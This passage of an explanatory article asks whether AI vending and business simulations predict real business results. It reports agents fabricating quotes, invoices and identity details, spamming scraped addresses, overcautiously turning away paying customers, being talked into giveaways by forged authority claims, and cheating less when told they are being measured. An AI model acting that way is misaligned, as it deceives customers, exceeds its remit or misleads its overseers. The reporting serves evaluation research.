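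Both findings could be correct. Anthropic used its standard audit scenarios, while Andon Labs gave the model one goal and a year of competition. A model could deceive less often across many situations and still do it readily when money is the only measure of success. But the two tests also ranked the models differently. Anthropic rated Opus 5 as better behaved than Opus 4.8, whereas in the vending simulation Opus 5 invented quotes and Andon Labs found no such deception by Opus 4.8. Someone who wanted the more honest of the two to negotiate with suppliers would therefore choose a different model depending on which test they used.

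## Do results in a simulation predict results in a real business?

The evidence so far suggests that simulation results only partly predict results in a real business. Agents mispriced goods and made up facts in both simulations and real shops. But the simulations didn't show how easily real customers could talk an agent into giving its stock away, which was the most expensive failure in the early trials. Nobody seems to have tested the same set of models in both a simulation and a comparable real business to see whether they rank the same.

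### Which parts come from real shops?

Very little in the first Vending-Bench predicts results in a real business, because GPT-4o made up how sales responded to prices and played the suppliers. Backlund and Petersson report no comparison of its simulated sales with those of a real machine. AutoVend's total sales were close to those of real machines, but its designers also assumed how sales would respond to prices.

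Real customers get used to higher prices, but the simulated customers in Vending-Bench don't. Each product in the simulation keeps the same reference price all year, so a price rise reduces sales by the same proportion on its 100th day as on its first. In a field experiment with more than 800 vending machines, fewer people came to a machine just after its prices went up, but they gradually returned. An agent that judged a price rise after one week would be right about its lasting effect in the simulation, but in a real business it would overestimate the lasting loss of sales.

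Simulated suppliers may also behave differently from real ones. Andon Labs took many of Vending-Bench 2's difficulties from its own vending machines, so those difficulties probably happen in real life. Futurism describes a run in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before getting an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have closed. But Andon Labs decides how often such things happen in the simulation, and that determines how much a trusting agent loses. A language model playing a wholesaler may give in to arguments that a real sales manager would ignore.

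The customers are the least realistic part of the simulation. A formula decides what they buy, and in the second version some also write to ask for refunds. None of them jokes, begs for a discount or pretends to be someone else.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic describes a real shop as the "logical next step" after Vending-Bench. For Project Vend, Andon Labs put a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office in early 2025. In the Latent Space interview, Backlund says Andon Labs used almost the same code as the simulation and replaced the simulated parts. The first version took about three days to build.

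The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its makers expected it to study the sales data, test new snacks and drop the ones that sold badly. But Anthropic's staff could message it on Slack, a workplace chat program, and they used this to order strange things, including metal cubes, which became very popular. Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid, handed out discount codes, and told customers to send money to a payment account that didn't exist. When somebody offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. After about a month, its balance had fallen from $1,000 to less than $800.

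Petersson blames the model's training as a helpful assistant, which inclines it to say yes when a customer asks for something free. Andon Labs wanted an entrepreneur that would stock an unusual item only if several people asked for it, but Claudius treated every request as an instruction.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius got newer models and better tools for tracking costs. It also got a boss, another agent called Seymour Cash, which was instructed to put profit first. Discounts fell by about 80%, according to Anthropic, but Seymour approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Backlund says that Claudius would explain why a customer deserved an exception, and the two would agree after some discussion. Anthropic gave more credit to making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before it promised anything.

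Customers interfered with the choice of Claudius's boss. Claudius held a vote on the name of the new agent that would manage it, and one man persuaded it that every Apple employee had voted for his suggestion, which gave him about 164,000 votes. Another man convinced Claudius that the vote was for the job itself, won, and was in charge of Claudius until he resigned the next day.

By August 2025, AI companies and similar firms had seven such machines in their offices, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, but for a fee Andon Labs' staff could help with orders and physical work such as restocking.

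The machine at Anthropic improved a lot. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Petersson saying of it, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." But in the Latent Space interview the same year, he said models were still "way worse" than a person at Vending-Bench.

Both could be true if an office fridge is an easier business than the simulated one. Its customers are well paid, work a few steps away and tell the agent what they want. Andon Labs' $63,000 estimate for the simulation may also be too high, since Petersson describes it as a guess at what "a decent human would do". He doesn't mention a person running the office machine for comparison, and his company has an interest in the machine looking good.

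### A free-for-all in a newsroom

The Wall Street Journal's newsroom got its own vending machine in late 2025 and published the results that December. The agent started with $1,000 and ended more than $1,000 in debt. It bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* also lists these purchases.

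It took one journalist well over a hundred messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it eventually made everything free. Andon Labs then added a boss agent, Seymour Cash, to keep order. A journalist presented a forged document saying the company's board had suspended Seymour Cash's powers, and the prices went back to zero.

Neither reporters trying to break a machine nor Anthropic's employees, who test AI for a living, are typical customers. Petersson calls the range of people at Anthropic "very narrow". A machine in a dentist's waiting room would probably attract fewer forgeries. But ordinary people might become just as persistent if they heard that a machine gives away games consoles.

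### Old failures and new ones

| What happened in a real trial | Had simulations shown it? |
|---|---|
| Selling goods below cost | Partly, since simulated agents often set bad prices or overpaid |
| Making up facts, such as a payment account | Yes |
| Losing touch with reality | Yes, in the 2025 breakdowns |
| Giving stock away to customers who kept asking | No |
| Believing forged papers and false claims of authority | Only a little, through dishonest suppliers |
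| One agent buying what another had told it not to buy | No |

At the end of March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, then told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Later, Claudius and Seymour sometimes wrote to each other all night, and their messages turned into capital letters, emojis and religious language. Petersson suspects that the agents' own words had filled their context windows and crowded out information about the business. The breakdowns in simulation plausibly had a similar cause.

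Claudius had so many customers that Andon Labs ran several copies of it in parallel. Seymour told it not to buy a certain item, but Claudius had already started to check out and bought the item before reading the message. This could not have happened in Vending-Bench, where one agent works through one inbox.

The giveaways are more surprising because simulated agents have made the opposite mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 kept $3.50 that it had promised a customer, while Claudius gave away whole products to people who asked politely. Claudius ran on an older model that behaved more like an assistant, which explains part of the difference. But the setting must matter too. Real customers who are refused a refund may come back with friends and a more persuasive story, while simulated ones do no damage. A designer could add more persistent customers to a simulation by having a language model play them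 and try to get a free console.

### A shop and a café

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. An agent called Luna runs a physical shop with a three-year lease and human employees. Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the lease and gave Mona a budget and full authority over the operation.

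"Boomed" is hard to judge, because sales alone don't show whether a café covers its rent and wages. *Andon Labs*, a page that tracks news about the company, reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor (more than $4,000) and an event on which Mona accepted a loss in return for publicity. Food also spoils, a problem that a vending machine full of crisps hardly tests, and the Latent Space interview mentions rotten tomatoes.

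In September 2026 Andon Labs launched Pion, a platform where a person sets the strategy and agents with access to e-mail, a phone, a browser and bank accounts run the business. Its projects were still losing money then, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес*.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs then used Pion for a much harder test, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), in which agents have to think of a business, build it and find real customers. Three models each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business, and had 77 hours to make as much profit as they could.

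*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the rules. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a website and e-mail. It could not contact strangers to sell to them. It had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours and sell something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. Faisal says no human help was allowed but also mentions tasks that agents passed to a human, so the rule can't have been absolute.

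All 15 businesses lost money. In the table, spending is revenue plus losses, and it leaves out the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average spending per business | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 |

Astra won without selling anything. Faisal quotes Andon Labs as explaining that Astra calculated "that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Andon Labs added that Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

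Astra's caution was right by the benchmark's measure. An agent that left all five accounts untouched would have done even better, because every result in the table is a loss. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which agents can run a business. Astra also read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times.

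Astra's lead over Claude isn't secure either, because with five businesses each, a gap that size could easily be chance. Losses per business ranged from $18 for Astra's Exhibit Volume to $503 for Claude's Same Day Funeral Programs. Without that funeral business, Claude's average loss would have been about $128. The gap between Astra and Gemini is harder to attribute to chance.

A longer test might well have changed the order. Claude's most promising business was probably Rescheck Desk, which prepared energy reports that builders need for permits. It made four sales for $316, or $79 each, and spent about $450, or $112 per sale. Some of that must have been one-off set-up cost, and cheaper advertising or a higher price might close the $33 gap. The funeral business brought in about $169 per sale but spent about $420, so it was much further from covering its costs.

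All 12 sales in the test came from Google advertisements. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, while Faisal puts the usual rate for businesses run by people at about 4%. At 4%, the same visitors would have brought Claude about $1,640 in revenue, against total spending of roughly $1,710. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, Claude would have won with a loss of about $14 per business.

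Vending-Bench can't reveal this weakness because its machine already stands where people walk past. The agent only has to sell to them and spends nothing on finding them. In MMM-Bench, finding customers seems to have been the biggest expense.

The results also don't match the simulated ones well, though the model versions differ. In Vending-Bench 2's November standings, the best Gemini model came first, the best GPT model second and Claude Fable 5.2 twelfth. In MMM-Bench, GPT came first, Claude second and Gemini last. Of the three pairs, only GPT and Claude finished in the same order both times.

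### Real money and false invoices

Deception, at least, also occurs when agents handle real money. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None made any revenue.

Qwen 3.8 sent so many sales e-mails that its e-mail providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices for work it had never done. The false invoices from the trial totalled $12,431, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled them all. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an internet forum and sent them all advertising, until one of them complained in public. Another agent, Muse, was idle for more than 40 hours in a row. The agents spent about $360 on purchases, while running the models cost about $2,800.

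Lying to simulated suppliers therefore predicted dishonesty in real business for AI agents in general, but not for every model. In MMM-Bench, Gemini twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity". Its predecessor, Fable 5, had lied readily to simulated suppliers. Fable 5.2 might be more honest in general, or only more honest with real websites. Running both models in both settings would show which explanation is right.

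### When the agent recognises the test

Results in a simulation may differ from those in a real business because a model can recognise a test. Fable 5.2 recognised the test in Vending-Bench 2, where it grew suspicious, ordered cautiously and finished twelfth with $9,628. It might have earned much more in a business it believed was real.

Andon Labs considers unwillingness to take risks only part of the reason for the poor result, 新智元 reports. Suspicion might explain the agent's small orders, and perhaps its weak haggling with suppliers it thought were fake, but it doesn't easily explain the agent's trouble remembering things. The score also isn't unusually low for a recent Claude model. Claude Opus 5.5 had earned about $400 less in September, so there may be little lost profit to explain.

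*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides better evidence that recognition changes behavior. It describes a small experiment on cheating, using a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra sentence telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with it |
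|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The result covers only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But the drop for Fable 5.2 is large, so the model could look much more honest in a test it recognises than it is elsewhere.

Andon Labs saw the opposite effect in an experiment that Backlund mentions in the Latent Space interview. Agents in Vending-Bench behaved worse when the company told them that they were in a simulation and that their actions affected nobody. Telling agents this is different from telling them that somebody is measuring their conduct. An agent that works out on its own that it is in a simulation could conclude either that it is being measured or that its actions harm no one, so even if we know it has recognised the test, we can't tell whether its honesty score is too high or too low.

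AI models are recognizing tests more often. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested affected a real choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic barely estimated how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

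The effect of recognising a business simulation as a test would be fairly easy to estimate. A designer could turn the vending machine into a flower stall, for example, with new names and a new daily fee but the same demand formula. If Fable 5.2 then stopped suspecting its suppliers and placed larger orders, the difference in profit would show roughly how much it had lost by recognising the test. The model might recognise the flower stall as a test too, so the designer would need to check its reasoning in every run.

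### Do business games predict people's careers?

Business schools have used management games since the 1950s, and teachers wondered long before AI agents existed whether the students who won would also do well in business.

The evidence is thin and mixed. In 1982 Norris and Snyder found no link between students' results in a game and their later careers. In 1986 Joseph Wolfe and Richard Roberts reported that students who did better in a management game had also done better on some measures of career success five years later. In a second five-year study, published in 1993, they looked at what teammates had thought of each other during the game, since in most such games the profit belongs to a team.

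Even a strong correlation between game scores and career success would not show that the game measures business skill, because cleverness and ambition may help students both win games and get promoted. An employer could still use the scores to predict who will do well, but a developer who trains an agent on the game could raise its score without improving whatever made the score a good predictor.

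Employers have much more data on assessment centres, where candidates carry out simulated work tasks such as dealing with a full inbox. A 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues put the average correlation between assessment-centre scores and later job performance at about 0.29. With a correlation that size, the candidate who does better in the simulation is the better worker about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful to a company that hires hundreds of people, but it is little help in choosing between two candidates.

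Agents could be easier to predict than people, because every copy of a model starts out the same and can be tested many times. But a top-ranked model may have a successor two months later, so a useful study would have to finish within months.

Andon Labs is in a good position to compare simulated and real results, since it has both a simulation and real vending machines. It could take 12 models with Vending-Bench 2 scores and let each run several office machines for a few weeks, rotating the models so that none always got the busiest office. With 12 models, a rank correlation below about 0.59 between simulated and real profits could easily be due to chance. The study should also count giveaways and false promises in both settings, because the simulation might predict how an agent treats real customers even if it doesn't predict profits.
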